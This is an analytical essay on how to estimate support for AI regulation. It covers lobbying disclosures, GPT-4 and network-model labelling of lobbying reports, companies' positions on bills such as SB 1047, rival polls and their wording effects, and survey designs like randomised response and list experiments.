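Colorado's 2024 AI Act, SB24-205, sets standards for developing and using AI systems. FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, another copy of the state's records, lists three positions on the bill for the Colorado AFL-CIO, a union federation: opposing from 12 April, "amending" from 4 May and monitoring from 6 May, all until 30 June. The federation's representative also testified against the bill at a House committee hearing, according to the Colorado General Assembly.

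An analyst would classify the federation as an opponent based on the first entry, but as neutral based on the last. The Senate passed the bill on 3 May, the day before the federation began to soften its position. The federation may have been satisfied with changes to the bill, or it may have decided the bill would pass anyway.

Meta has conflicting entries too. One of its lobbyists was listed as amending the bill from 19 April, while the firm Headwaters Strategies listed Meta as monitoring it from 6 May. Headwaters entered the same position that day for Tesla and the cable company Charter Communications. This looks more like a firm catching up on paperwork than three companies independently reaching the same view, so the earlier entry is probably better evidence of what Meta wanted.

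Google, Microsoft and Salesforce were also labeled "amending." The label applies both to supporters who want to fix a flaw and to opponents who want to remove the bill's substance, so the analyst needs to see the amendments each company requested.

Some opposition appeared only after the bill passed, so a count taken on the day of the final vote would have missed it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, registered its opposition on 24 May, a week after the governor signed the bill. David Stauss, a lawyer quoted by PYMNTS, said that start-ups and venture capitalists began arguing "almost immediately" after the law passed that it would hurt innovation.

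Colorado's legislature reopened its 2024 AI Act at a special session in August 2025. More than 100 organisations hired about 150 lobbyists to influence one of the bills to rewrite it, according to an Axios Denver analysis quoted in Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act*. TechNet, a trade group, praised another bill, HB25B-1008, which would make AI systems disclose that they are not human. Its executive director called the bill "a big step in the right direction from SB 205", the 2024 Act, according to Colorado Politics' *New AI bill in Colorado would mandate disclosure of ‘non-human’ nature* (2025). Business Law Today describes the bill as a near-total repeal of that Act. Read alone, TechNet's praise could be mistaken for support for a new AI rule, but TechNet was comparing the bill with a stricter law already enacted and may have preferred no law to either.

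### Inferring positions from lobbying reports

Federal lobbyists sometimes volunteer a position in the free-text part of their reports, for example by writing that they worked to "defeat" a bill. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Interest Group Positions on Legislation*, searched reports from 2009 to 2022 for such statements. They selected lines that named a bill and contained a word suggesting a position, then used the language model GPT-4 to label each line as supporting, opposing, amending or monitoring the bill, or as a mere mention if the text was unclear.

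GPT-4 agreed with human readers 96.9% of the time, but this figure overstates its accuracy because the test used only the 391 lines that two of the researchers, working independently, had labelled the same way. A model is more likely to mislabel lines that experts read differently. A harder test compared GPT-4's labels with positions that the transparency organisation MapLight had collected by hand from public sources, and the two matched in 91% of 1,182 cases. Some of the mismatches may not be GPT-4's errors, since some groups may have told Congress one thing and the public another.

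Most reports don't give a position. For these, Kim and colleagues trained a second model on the network of groups, lobbyists, bills and legislators. If two groups usually lobby alike and one has declared a position on a bill, the model predicts that the other shares it. It was right 78.5% of the time. It scored 79 out of 100 for support but only 64 for opposition on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The published dataset includes only predictions that the model gave a probability above 90%, so its labels should be more reliable than the model's predictions overall.

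The network model produced 70% of the 279,104 positions in the dataset. Counting only positions for or against, 9% of those from the network model are against, compared with 19% of those labelled by GPT-4. Groups that say nothing in their reports may be less hostile, or the model may overlook opponents, the category it handles worst. An analyst estimating support for an AI bill would want to know which, because overlooking opponents would make support look too high.

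The network model also assumes that similar groups want similar things, which refines the assumption that silent stakeholders resemble those that spoke. It would probably do badly with AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic are in the same industry and lobby on the same subjects, so a model could easily give them the same position on pre-emption.

The network model built by Kim and colleagues can't identify conditional support either. They originally kept "amend" separate from "monitor", but merged the two because the model predicted "amend" so inaccurately. It would therefore group a company asking for one change to an audit clause with companies that were only watching.

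For bills that were eventually vetoed, opposition and requests for amendment rose sharply after both chambers had passed the bill. Kim and colleagues suspect that opponents saw a last chance to stop the bill, or that press attention alerted new opponents. Filings on a bill still in committee, such as the FRONTIER Act, will therefore tend to understate the opposition it would meet later.

### Placing groups and legislators on one scale

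If a group has taken positions on many bills, an analyst can use those positions to predict where it stands on a bill it hasn't mentioned. *Polarized Pluralism* (Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz, 2020) places more than 2,600 interest groups and 950 members of Congress on a single scale by combining groups' positions on bills with members' votes on the same bills. A group whose positions match conservative members' votes ends up near those members on the scale.

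Models of this type usually give each participant a position *x* on a line, called an ideal point, and each bill a dividing point *c*. A common version sets the probability of support at

1 / (1 + e^(−*b*(*x* − *c*))),

where *b* measures how sharply the bill separates the two ends of the line. If *c* is 0 and *b* is 2, a group at 0.5 has a 73% chance of supporting the bill and a group at −0.5 has a 27% chance. The computer looks for the values of *x*, *b* and *c* that best fit all the recorded positions and votes.

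Crosson and colleagues found little conservative skew among the groups when each counted equally. The skew reappeared when they gave more weight to groups that spent more on lobbying and on campaign contributions through political action committees. Support can therefore look different depending on whether organisations are counted equally or weighted by spending, and anyone reporting support for an AI bill should specify which measure they used.

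The scale covers only groups that took positions on bills. Hall and colleagues point out that legislators vote on most of what reaches the floor, but most interest groups say nothing about most bills. An anti-abortion group might sit at the conservative end of the scale and have no view on a conservative tax bill, yet the scale would predict that it supports the bill.

Specialised groups may not appear on the scale at all. When Kim and colleagues built a similar one, they included only groups with positions on at least ten bills, and only bills on which at least ten groups had positions. That left 1,796 of their 12,032 groups. A new organisation that works only on AI safety could easily miss these thresholds. The recorded positions also depend on who collected them. *Large-N Bill Positions Data from MapLight.org* (2020), which describes some 130,000 of MapLight's records, warns that the organisation's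 research process affected what they cover.

A left–right scale may also fit AI policy poorly. The Senate's 99–1 vote on the state moratorium adds almost no information to the model, since nearly everyone voted the same way. The main dispute over pre-emption has split both the Republican Party and the AI industry.

Campaign donations are no substitute for recorded positions. Kim and colleagues compared their scale of groups' positions on bills with a scale based on donations. Across the 218 groups that appeared in both, the correlation was only 0.19, so donations explain less than 4% of the variation in positions. Donors may give to whoever chairs the relevant committee, whatever that person believes.

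### What companies told the public and what they told lawmakers

Researchers can compare a company's letters and meetings with its public statements. A documented contradiction is a case in which a company told two audiences opposite things about the same text at about the same time. Several well-known cases look like contradictions but don't meet this definition.

The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind both signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Over roughly the same period, both companies lobbied European officials to keep strict obligations off general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules. OpenAI argued that models like GPT-4 should face strict obligations only when someone adapted them for a particular use. Google said rules should apply further down the supply chain, to the businesses that build products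 on such models.

Accepting those arguments would have moved legal duties from the developers to their customers, which is reason enough for suspicion. But a person can fear extinction from AI and still think the Act's "high-risk" category is the wrong way to prevent it. The statement didn't mention any law, so lobbying against a particular clause doesn't contradict it. The lobbying does show that signing the statement was poor evidence of support for the Act.

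Companies' positions on California's SB 1047 are clearer because they wrote to legislators about the bill's text. The reasons in this table come mostly from the Future of Life Institute.

| Company | Position on SB 1047 | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Support if amended", later cautiously favourable | Benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs" |
| Google | "Oppose unless amended" | Burdens on developers; state rules could fragment regulation |
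| Meta | "Concerns" | Requirements too broad; could hinder innovation |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Could disadvantage US firms and drive research abroad |
| xAI | Supported by its chief executive, Elon Musk | Society regulates other risky technologies |

A company that would accept a bill with three changes and reject it without them could honestly describe its position as either "support if amended" or "oppose unless amended". The labels differ in what they suggest about the existing text and in how cooperative they sound, so an analyst should record the requested changes as well as the label.

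When a company says it would support a bill if amended, observers can check what it does once it gets the amendments. Legislators softened key provisions of one bill after Anthropic raised concerns, and the company's chief executive then wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. This is consistent with a sincere "support if amended", but it is weaker than an endorsement, because someone who thinks a bill is slightly better than nothing may still prefer a veto if they expect a better bill next year.

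OpenAI's position appears to have changed more. In 2024 it objected to requirements in SB 1047 that included third-party evaluations and incident reporting. By September 2026 it backed the FRONTIER Act's audit requirement. But SB 1047 was a state bill, and OpenAI had argued in 2025 for a single national framework. The July security incident also happened between the two positions. OpenAI may have changed its mind about audits, or it may always have been willing to accept them in exchange for pre-emption.

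A company's position on a bill deserves more weight if it was taken while the outcome was still open. Once a law is no longer in doubt, a company gives up nothing by praising it and may gain goodwill. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed, and the friendly statement that Matsui quoted came only afterwards. Meta called the law a step in the right direction once the legislature had passed it.

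Some explanations are more informative than others. Google, Meta and OpenAI have each said that more than one proposal would hinder innovation. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius et al., 2026) found "regulation stifles innovation" among the most common justifications in 100 news articles on AI. A company could give this reason for opposing almost any rule, so it reveals little about the specific bill. An objection to a particular threshold or deadline is more useful, because lawmakers can change it and see whether the company then supports the bill.

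### Opposition through trade associations

A company can leave an unpopular position to its trade association. In 2025, the trade association CCIA and Tech:NYC, a local technology group, each wrote to New York's governor asking for a veto of the RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of frontier models. The Future of Life Institute's table lists this opposition under both Google and Meta because both companies have ties to the two groups. Someone counting the entries would record Google and Meta as two opponents, although neither company sent either letter.

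An association's position can badly misrepresent its members' views. Suppose four of an association's 20 members strongly oppose an audit rule, two favour it and 14 don't care. The association may well oppose the rule, since the four care most and no other member will argue with them about it. A researcher who assigned the association's position to every member would then count 20 opponents instead of four.

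If a company belongs to an association that opposes a bill, its own neutral filing is weak evidence that it has no view. On Colorado's 2024 Act, CCIA registered as opposing while Google registered as amending. Google may have disagreed with CCIA, or it may have been content to let CCIA oppose the law while it kept good relations with the sponsors. The same two explanations are possible for HB25-1212, which TechNet opposed while Google, Amazon and Apple monitored it.

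Public disagreement with an association is much stronger evidence of a member company's position, because the company loses goodwill by disagreeing. Minutes of the meeting where the association chose its position, or a record of which members drafted its letter, would be even better evidence. Without these, an analyst can count the association as one organisation and record its members' positions as unknown unless they have spoken for themselves.

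### Consultation replies and funded endorsers

Governments also invite written comments on proposals. These can be more informative than a lobbying register because companies explain what they want and why in their own words. When the White House requested comments on its AI Action Plan in 2025, Google, Meta and OpenAI all asked for federal pre-emption.

The number of replies to a consultation is much less useful. Anyone can submit one, and a campaign can produce thousands. One Illinois bill in the CHORUS dataset attracted nearly 90,000 testimony positions across its versions. That shows somebody organised well, but it doesn't show what share of any group supported the bill.

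Researchers can compare the texts of replies automatically. *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023) matches lobby groups' position papers with the speeches and amendments of members of the European Parliament. Similar wording can help trace where an argument came from, but it can't show on its own that one side persuaded the other, because people who already agree often make the same points.

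The same problem arises when a charity comments on a rule affecting a company that funds it. Suppose charities ask for the same change as the company in 30% of cases when it funds them and 10% when it doesn't. The grants may have caused some of this 20-point gap, but the company may also have chosen to fund charities that already agreed with it. Following the same charities over time is a better test. If the funded charities agreed with the company 25% of the time before they received grants, the grants can account for only about five points of the gap, and less if agreement also rose among unfunded charities.

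An estimate of support can count one preference several times. If one company funds eight of a bill's 20 endorsers, the list might represent 20 independent judgements, or as few as 13 if all eight simply reflect the company's view. An analyst can report the total with and without the eight. Excluding them altogether would go too far, since a charity can hold a sincere view and take a donation from someone who shares it.

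Experts think such indirect influence is common. In early 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy specialists for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. Influence through academics and think tanks came up in 10 interviews, and shaping which issues policymakers consider came up in 15. Lobbying reports don't have to include any of this. But Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, so these are outsiders' accounts of what companies do.

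### Supporting what you cannot stop

A company may support a rule even though it would prefer no rule at all, because it expects something worse if the rule fails. Suppose a mild audit law would cost a developer $2 million and a strict one would cost it $10 million. If the mild bill fails, there is a 50% chance that the strict one passes. Blocking the mild bill then has an expected cost of $5 million, so the developer does better by supporting it.

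Another developer may want the same bill for its own sake, perhaps because it already pays for outside audits and the law would make its rivals pay too. Both companies can write identical letters of support, but only the second would keep supporting the bill if the strict law became unlikely. If the chance of the strict law fell from 50% to 5%, the first developer's expected loss from blocking the mild bill would be only 0.5, and it would start to oppose the bill.

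Analysts who take endorsements at face value will conclude that business wanted the law all along, while those who assume that business always opposes regulation will dismiss the second company's support as tactical. Letters and internal documents written before regulation was a serious threat help to distinguish the two cases, because a company then had little reason to settle for a mild rule. Reasons given in public hearings are less reliable. Hall and colleagues, citing the political scientist David Broockman, note that organisations may have a stronger incentive to obscure their preferences there than in private lobbying.

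The FRONTIER Act may test OpenAI's support for audits, because Trahan's November outline would remove much of the relief from state laws that the July bill offered developers. If OpenAI still backs the audit requirement under those terms, it will be easier to believe that it wants the audits. If it withdraws its support, its backing in September probably depended on that relief.

The first developer prefers the mild law to what it expects if the bill fails, but it would prefer no law at all. Whether it counts as a supporter therefore depends on the alternative, which an estimate of support should state. A legislator who wants to know whether companies will fight the bill needs to compare it with what they expect if it fails. One who wants to know whether they will help to repeal it later needs to compare it with no law.

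### What share prices can add

Investors also trade on their opinions about a bill. An event study measures how much a company's share price moved when news about the bill arrived, compared with how much it was expected to move without that news.

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion falls by 1.5% on the day an audit bill unexpectedly clears a committee, while similar companies that the bill doesn't cover fall by 0.3%. The remaining 1.2%, or $12 billion, is an estimate of the effect of the news. Investors already thought the bill might pass, so this is only part of the law's expected cost. If the vote raised the chance of passage from 30% to 60%, the drop reflects 30% of that cost, which implies that investors expect the law to reduce the company's value by 4%, or $40 billion.

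The estimate is fragile. Nobody can observe the probabilities directly, and if investors had raised the chance by only 15 points, the implied cost would double. A competitor's release of a new model on the same day could also explain the whole fall in the share price. The method works only for companies with traded shares, which excludes privately held developers, and a conglomerate's AI business may be too small for the effect to show in its share price.

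Even a perfect estimate would measure only the expected cost to shareholders, not support for the measure. Executives may accept a costly rule because they fear an accident, or because they want to slow down and can't do so alone. Employees may want it for the same reasons and bear almost none of the cost. A rise in the share price is just as ambiguous, because investors may be relieved that a bill is milder than they feared even if the company would still prefer no bill.

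## Surveys, and designs that protect the respondent

Surveys can reach stakeholders who haven't signed anything, voted or hired a lobbyist. If a pollster picks 1,000 people at random and they all answer honestly, the estimate will usually be within about three percentage points of the true national support rate. In practice, many people don't answer, some hide what they think, and the wording of the question can affect the result more than either problem.

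### What direct questions find

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. It asked how much they agreed that AI "requires regulation", and found strong support in all seven countries. But the question mentioned no specific rule or drawback, so people had little to disagree with.

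Lundgren and Tallberg therefore added a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between pairs of invented proposals whose features vary at random. Each proposal favoured either safety or innovation, put either governments or technology companies in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally. Respondents chose proposals that favoured safety 12 percentage points more often than those that favoured innovation, about four times the effect of either other feature. In China the preference for safety was small enough to be due to chance.

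A direct question about the same trade-off gives a much starker result. In May 2026, 80% of American voters put protecting the public first and 19% put innovation first, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). The findings are compatible because the 12 points measure how much one feature sways a choice that also depends on two others, not how many people care more about safety.

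Polls on specific measures also find large majorities. GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) describes a poll, sponsored by Anthropic, in which 75% of Massachusetts voters supported a bill that would require major developers to create safety frameworks. Program for Public Consultation's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 80% nationally favoured a new federal agency to oversee AI. In September, 68% of likely voters backed a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

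A pause is far more drastic than a safety framework, yet it had only seven points less support than the Massachusetts bill. The public may really want strict rules, but many respondents may also approve of almost any proposal that sounds protective. These polls can't separate these two explanations.

### Rival polls on SB 1047

Campaigners on both sides commissioned polls on SB 1047, the California safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. That May, David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) found 77% support. The pollsters told voters that companies would have to test their most powerful systems and add "reasonable safeguards" if a system could cause catastrophic harm, such as shutting down the power grid. They included no argument against the bill. The American Prospect reports that the poll was commissioned by the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a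 co-sponsor of the bill.

In August the California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll in which 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) contains the full questions. Respondents read in one question that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California, and in the next that "small startup companies" might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they didn't carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". But the bill covered only developers that spent more than $100 million on training a model.

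The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, included arguments from both sides. AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) found 59% in favour in July. After critics objected to its earlier polls, AIPI wrote new questions with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of the bill, and found 62% in favour (*2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*). In the same week, another co-sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, commissioned a national YouGov poll with wording close to that of the May survey. Its *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) reports 78% in favour.

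| Poll | Arguments that respondents read | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | For only | 77% | not given |
| AIPI, July | Both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | Against only | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI with Dean Ball, September | Both sides | 62% | 25% |
| Economic Security Project Action, September | For only | 78% | 12% |

The highest and lowest support figures are 50 points apart. Where pollsters published a margin of error, it was 3 to 4 points, so sampling error cannot explain the gap. Timing and population probably can't either, because the two polls with nearly the same wording agreed to within a point, even though they were four months apart and only one was limited to California.

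Random assignment gives better evidence about wording than rival polls do. In 2024, researchers at Brigham Young University split 6,542 likely Utah voters into three groups and showed each group a different version of the same ballot measure. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Poll finds broad opposition* (2024) reports that most voters opposed giving legislators the power at issue, but a majority might have voted for it with the wording chosen by the legislature's leaders.

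The 62% figure is probably the most credible of the SB 1047 figures, since a sceptic helped write the question, but it should not be treated as a settled level of support. When the same respondents read further arguments from each side, 54% agreed more with the bill's supporters and 28% with its opponents. The split was 48% to 33% when they read which politicians, newspapers and scientists were on each side. Most voters had probably given the bill little thought before the pollster described it.

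The one-sided polls can still help estimate how many people hold firm views. About 28% backed the bill after reading only the case against it, and about 12% opposed it after reading only the case for it. The other 60% or so could apparently support or oppose it depending on the description. The estimate is rough because it compares Californians with voters nationwide.

Interest groups also choose which results to release. In *From Hootie to Harry (and Louise)* (2003), the political scientist Burdett Loomis describes a survey for a road builders' association in which people answered 20 questions about highways, security and infrastructure before one about a higher petrol tax. They supported the tax by 64% to 34%. Loomis doubts that the association would have published the results if most people had opposed the tax. He also argues that groups want accurate figures when they use polls to plan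 their own campaigns, so a campaign's private polling may be better evidence than its press releases.

### Why pre-emption polls seem to conflict

Polls on whether federal law should override state AI laws appear to contradict each other. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports that in early 2026, 52% of Americans wanted the federal government to lead on regulating AI, 15% wanted the states to lead and 33% were not sure. But the Institute for Family Studies, a critic of pre-emption, asked about a provision in a military spending bill that would "block states from regulating artificial intelligence", and found 57% opposed and 19% in favour (*Poll Americans reject AI preemption in NDAA 3 to 1*).

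A person can consistently give both answers if they want Congress to lead but don't want it to stop the states from doing more. The word "block" may have raised opposition, and so may the military spending bill, since some people dislike adding unrelated provisions to such bills. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* found 59% against the ten-year ban in the House's 2025 budget bill, but its question has the same problem.

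### Surveys of AI researchers and company staff

AI researchers are easier to sample than company staff because their names are on their papers. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues sent emails in mid-2024 to 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers, and analysed 4,260 responses. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. Of those invited, 5.3% finished it and 4.3% gave responses that were analysed.

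Of the researchers who replied, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. But 96% of those invited did not reply, and if we assume nothing about their opinions, the share of everyone invited who held this view could be anywhere from 4% to 99%.

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked people what worried them most about AI, and only 3% named a threat to humanity's existence. They take this as evidence that such risks get too much attention. But someone who worries most about misinformation may also think extinction is a serious danger, and a question that allows only one answer cannot show how many people do. The survey also took place two years before the security incidents of July 2026.

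A competing survey by the research project AI Impacts had a higher response rate. In 2023, 2,778 researchers answered, or 15% of those invited, according to *FAQ* by Grace, the survey's leader. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That makes some kinds of bias less likely, but researchers who worry about AI could still be more willing to reply than colleagues of the same age, country and field. The 2024 round again asked mainly about the pace of progress and its consequences, not about particular laws, according to *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

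A survey that did ask about laws suggests that AI researchers may want precautions without legislation. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports that, on a scale from −2 to 2, researchers averaged 0.79 for developers adopting safeguards now but −0.09 for governments passing regulation now. The public averaged 0.81 on regulation. These questions were about AI systems that might have feelings or experiences, so researchers could answer differently about audits. O'Donovan and colleagues describe an earlier Pew Research Center survey in which 1,013 AI experts shared the public's desire for more regulation.

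Company staff are a small part of these samples. Only 23% of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents worked in industry or the public sector, and most people in industry don't work for a leading developer. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers at universities and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the interviewees were not a random sample. AIPI's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* found 64% support for the bill among voters who worked in technology, an industry that includes far more than AI developers.

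There seems to be no published random-sample survey of staff at the leading AI companies. Outsiders lack a list of employees to sample from, and a company that surveys its own staff has little reason to publish an embarrassing result. There also seems to be no published survey of members of Congress on the FRONTIER Act. Legislators have good reason to refuse one, because an opponent could use a leaked answer in campaign advertising.

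### What "don't know" can hide

Analysts often discard "don't know" answers. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) excluded them from a German survey of 1,506 people when fewer than 50 had given that answer to a question. Excluding so few can shift a result by only about three percentage points. Excluding them would matter much more for the pre-emption question, on which a third of Americans were unsure.

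The YouGov poll on SB 1047 shows how misleading it can be to assume that unsure respondents lean the same way as everyone else. When "not sure" was an option, 78% supported the bill, 12% opposed it and 10% were unsure. Under that assumption, about 87% would have been in favour. The next question asked whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill, with no third option, and 80% chose "sign it". If nobody else changed sides, only about two in ten of the unsure chose signing. Their missing opinions were therefore nonignorable, though a few people may support the bill in general and still want the governor to reject it.

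The 80% in the headline of Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) is the level of support when respondents had no "not sure" option. Removing that option raised support by two points and opposition by eight, but the headline gives only the support figure.

People may also say "don't know" to avoid revealing an opinion. Berinsky (1999), in *The Two Faces of Public Opinion*, studied a 1992 survey that asked Americans whether the federal government should ensure that black and white children went to the same schools. Interviewers first asked whether people had an opinion, and 35.3% gave none. Of those who gave one, 49.4% were in favour. Berinsky suspected that some who gave no opinion opposed the policy but feared that saying so would make them look racist, whatever their reasons for opposing it.

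To test this, Berinsky used a selection model, which estimates together who gives an opinion and what that opinion is. It tests whether people who seem unusually willing to answer, given their age, education and other known traits, are also unusually favourable. He found a strong link, with a correlation of 0.75. Correcting for it lowered estimated support for school integration to 35.9%.

The correction implies that very few of the silent respondents favoured the policy. About 32% of all respondents had openly favoured it, so the support rate had to be between 32% and 67%. If the true rate was 35.9%, only about 11% of the silent respondents were in favour.

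Nobody knows the true level of support for school integration, so Berinsky also tested the method on an election, where he could compare its estimate with the actual vote. In polls taken days before the 1989 New York mayoral election, David Dinkins, who was black, led Rudolph Giuliani, who was white, by 14 to 18 points. Dinkins won by just over two points. Using a poll in which 14% of respondents were undecided, Berinsky estimated Dinkins's share of the two-candidate vote with and without the correction.

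| Dinkins's share of the two-candidate vote | |
|---|---|
| Estimate without the correction | 55.3% |
| Estimate with the correction | 51.8% |
| Election result | 51.2% |

This result is impressive, but it comes from one election. The correction also assumes that everyone who named a candidate told the truth, so it would miss Giuliani voters who claimed to support Dinkins.

On AI measures, people who answer "don't know" could be hiding either support or opposition, depending on whose disapproval they fear, and many respondents haven't heard of the bill. Before seeing the results, an analyst should decide which side is likely to be hiding its view.

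### Making each answer harmless

Berinsky's correction adjusts survey results after people have answered. Other methods try to get honest answers by making sure nobody can tell what any one person thinks.

In **randomised response**, chance sometimes decides the answer. Suppose a researcher asks employees whether they support an outside audit rule. Each employee privately rolls a die. Anyone who rolls 1 must say yes, anyone who rolls 6 must say no, and everyone else answers truthfully. A manager who learns that an employee said yes cannot be sure the employee supports the rule, because the employee may have rolled a 1.

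The researcher can still work out the support rate. If *π* is the true rate, the share who say yes is

1/6 + (4/6) × *π*.

If 40% say yes, then *π* = (0.40 − 1/6) / (4/6) = 35%.

This protection is only partial. If 35% of respondents support the measure, about 73% of those who say yes are supporters, so a yes still gives a suspicious manager some evidence. Having the die force an answer more often would protect respondents better, but the survey would collect fewer truthful answers.

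Some employees also won't say yes when their roll requires it, because it feels like admitting support. If a tenth of the staff say no whatever they roll, and they support the measure at the same rate as their colleagues, only 36% of all staff say yes, and the formula estimates support at 29% instead of 35%. The reluctance to reveal support that the method is meant to overcome can therefore still make its estimate too low.

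A **list experiment** asks only for a number. The researcher divides employees into two groups at random. The control group sees three harmless proposals, perhaps on office hours, travel and parental leave, and reports how many it supports. The treatment group sees the same three plus the audit rule. Since random assignment makes the groups alike on average, any difference in their counts should come from the added proposal:

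support rate = mean count in the treatment group − mean count in the control group.

If the treatment group averages 1.95 and the control group 1.60, estimated support for the audit rule is 35%.

An employee who says she supports two of the four proposals doesn't reveal her position on the audit rule, but one who says she supports all four does. To hide her support, she may report three instead, which makes the estimate too low. An employee who reports none reveals that he doesn't support the rule, which matters if opposing audits is the risky position. Researchers therefore choose the other three items to be harmless ones that few people would support or reject as a set.

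The **crosswise model** pairs the sensitive statement with a harmless one whose frequency is known. An employee might consider "I support the audit rule" and "My mother was born in January, February or March". She reports only whether her answers to the two statements are the same or different. If births are spread evenly over the year and 35% support the rule, the share who report "same" is

0.35 × 0.25 + 0.65 × 0.75 = 57.5%.

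A researcher who sees 57.5% can reverse the calculation to recover the 35%. Neither answer sounds like a confession, and nobody has to say anything false. Careless answers are a bigger danger. Random answers pull the estimate towards 50%, so if a fifth of respondents pick at random, it rises to 38%.

In an **endorsement experiment**, everyone rates the same little-known proposal, but half first learn that a particular organisation supports it. Nobody is asked directly for the sensitive opinion, which is what they think of the organisation. If the average rating is 3.1 out of 5 without the organisation's name and 3.4 with it, respondents probably think well of the organisation. This could show whether staff quietly sympathise with a campaign group that their employer dislikes, but it doesn't show what share of them support a safety measure.

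These methods protect respondents only if the respondents understand and trust them. An employee who answers through a personalised link on a work laptop may assume that the company can see everything, despite any promises in the instructions. The methods also do nothing about people who delete the invitation.

### The cost in precision

Hiding each person's answer adds noise to the total. The loss is largest for list experiments, because most of the variation in people's counts comes from the harmless items. If counts have a standard deviation of 1 and the two groups are the same size, the 95% margin of error for *n* people is

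1.96 × √(1/(*n*/2) + 1/(*n*/2)) = 3.92 / √*n*.

With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, compared with about 3 for a direct question. Reducing it to 3 points would take about 16,000 respondents, nearly three times Anthropic's LinkedIn headcount.

A protective method is worth using only if it removes more error than it adds. The last column of the table shows how much concealment would have to bias the answers to a direct question before each method gave a smaller typical error with 200 respondents. All figures assume that true support is 50% and that the protective method works perfectly.

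| Method | Margin with 1,000 people | Margin with 200 people | Bias needed to justify it with 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 3 points | 7 points | n/a |
| Randomised response | 5 points | 10 points | 4 points |
| Crosswise model | 6 points | 14 points | 6 points |
| List experiment | 12 points | 28 points | 14 points |

If a list experiment on 200 employees puts support for an audit rule at 50%, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 78%. Randomised response gives a much better estimate in a group this size, as long as people follow the die's instructions.

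The trade-off is even worse for groups small enough to survey completely. If all 435 members of the House answered a direct question honestly, there would be no sampling error. A list experiment on all 435 would still have a margin of error of about 19 points, because the result depends on which members are randomly assigned to which group. The method is useless for the five developers covered by the June draft of the FRONTIER Act.

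Combining several companies gives a larger sample but hides the differences between them. A pooled result of 45% could come from 45% support at every company, or from 70% at one and 20% at another. A researcher can also reduce noise by choosing harmless items on which most people's views are predictable, since counts then vary less. If the standard deviation of the counts fell from 1 to 0.7, the margin of error for 200 people would fall from 28 points to 19.

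### Testing a method against a known answer

Nobody can check the result of a protected survey by looking at individual answers, so researchers need cases where they already know the total. A secret ballot is ideal. Voters passed more than 40 measures restricting data centres in November 2026, and a researcher could ask a random sample of voters in one of those places how they had voted, with half answering directly and half using the die.

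Suppose 58% of voters had backed the restriction, 70% of those asked directly said they had, and randomised response gave an estimate of 60%. Randomised response would have removed most of the error. If both methods gave 70%, the more likely problem would be that the restriction's supporters were more willing to take the survey, which randomised response can't correct. The researcher would also need to ask soon after the vote, because people falsely remember having backed the winning side.

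Open letters offer a cheaper way to check these methods inside an AI company. About 10% of Anthropic's staff signed the Pacing the Frontier petition, according to the public list, so a randomised-response survey of 1,000 randomly chosen employees should find that 6–14% signed it. A result of 25% would suggest that people had misunderstood the instructions or that signers were much more likely to take part. Passing this test would not prove that the method can uncover a secret, because Anthropic's chief executive also signed, so few employees would need to hide their signatures. A list experiment on the same 1,000 people couldn't reliably distinguish 10% from zero.

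Researchers can also test a list experiment with a statement that is true of nobody, such as "I have met every member of Congress". Adding it to the list should leave the average count unchanged. If the average falls by 0.08, people are probably undercounting when the list is longer, and other estimates from lists of that length may be about eight percentage points too low.

This check matters because undercounting in a list experiment looks exactly like concealment. Suppose 60% of staff tell a pollster directly that they support their employer's position on audits, while a list experiment gives 50%. If the impossible statement scores −8%, undercounting accounts for most of the gap, and with only a few hundred respondents chance could easily explain the rest. The gap then wouldn't show that a tenth of the staff are pretending to agree.

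## Asking people what others think

Survey researchers also ask people what they think others believe, which is called a second-order belief. The answers can show whether members of a group misjudge one another, as in pluralistic ignorance. They can also provide information about people who won't answer for themselves, if someone who knows them is willing to answer.

### How far people misjudge support

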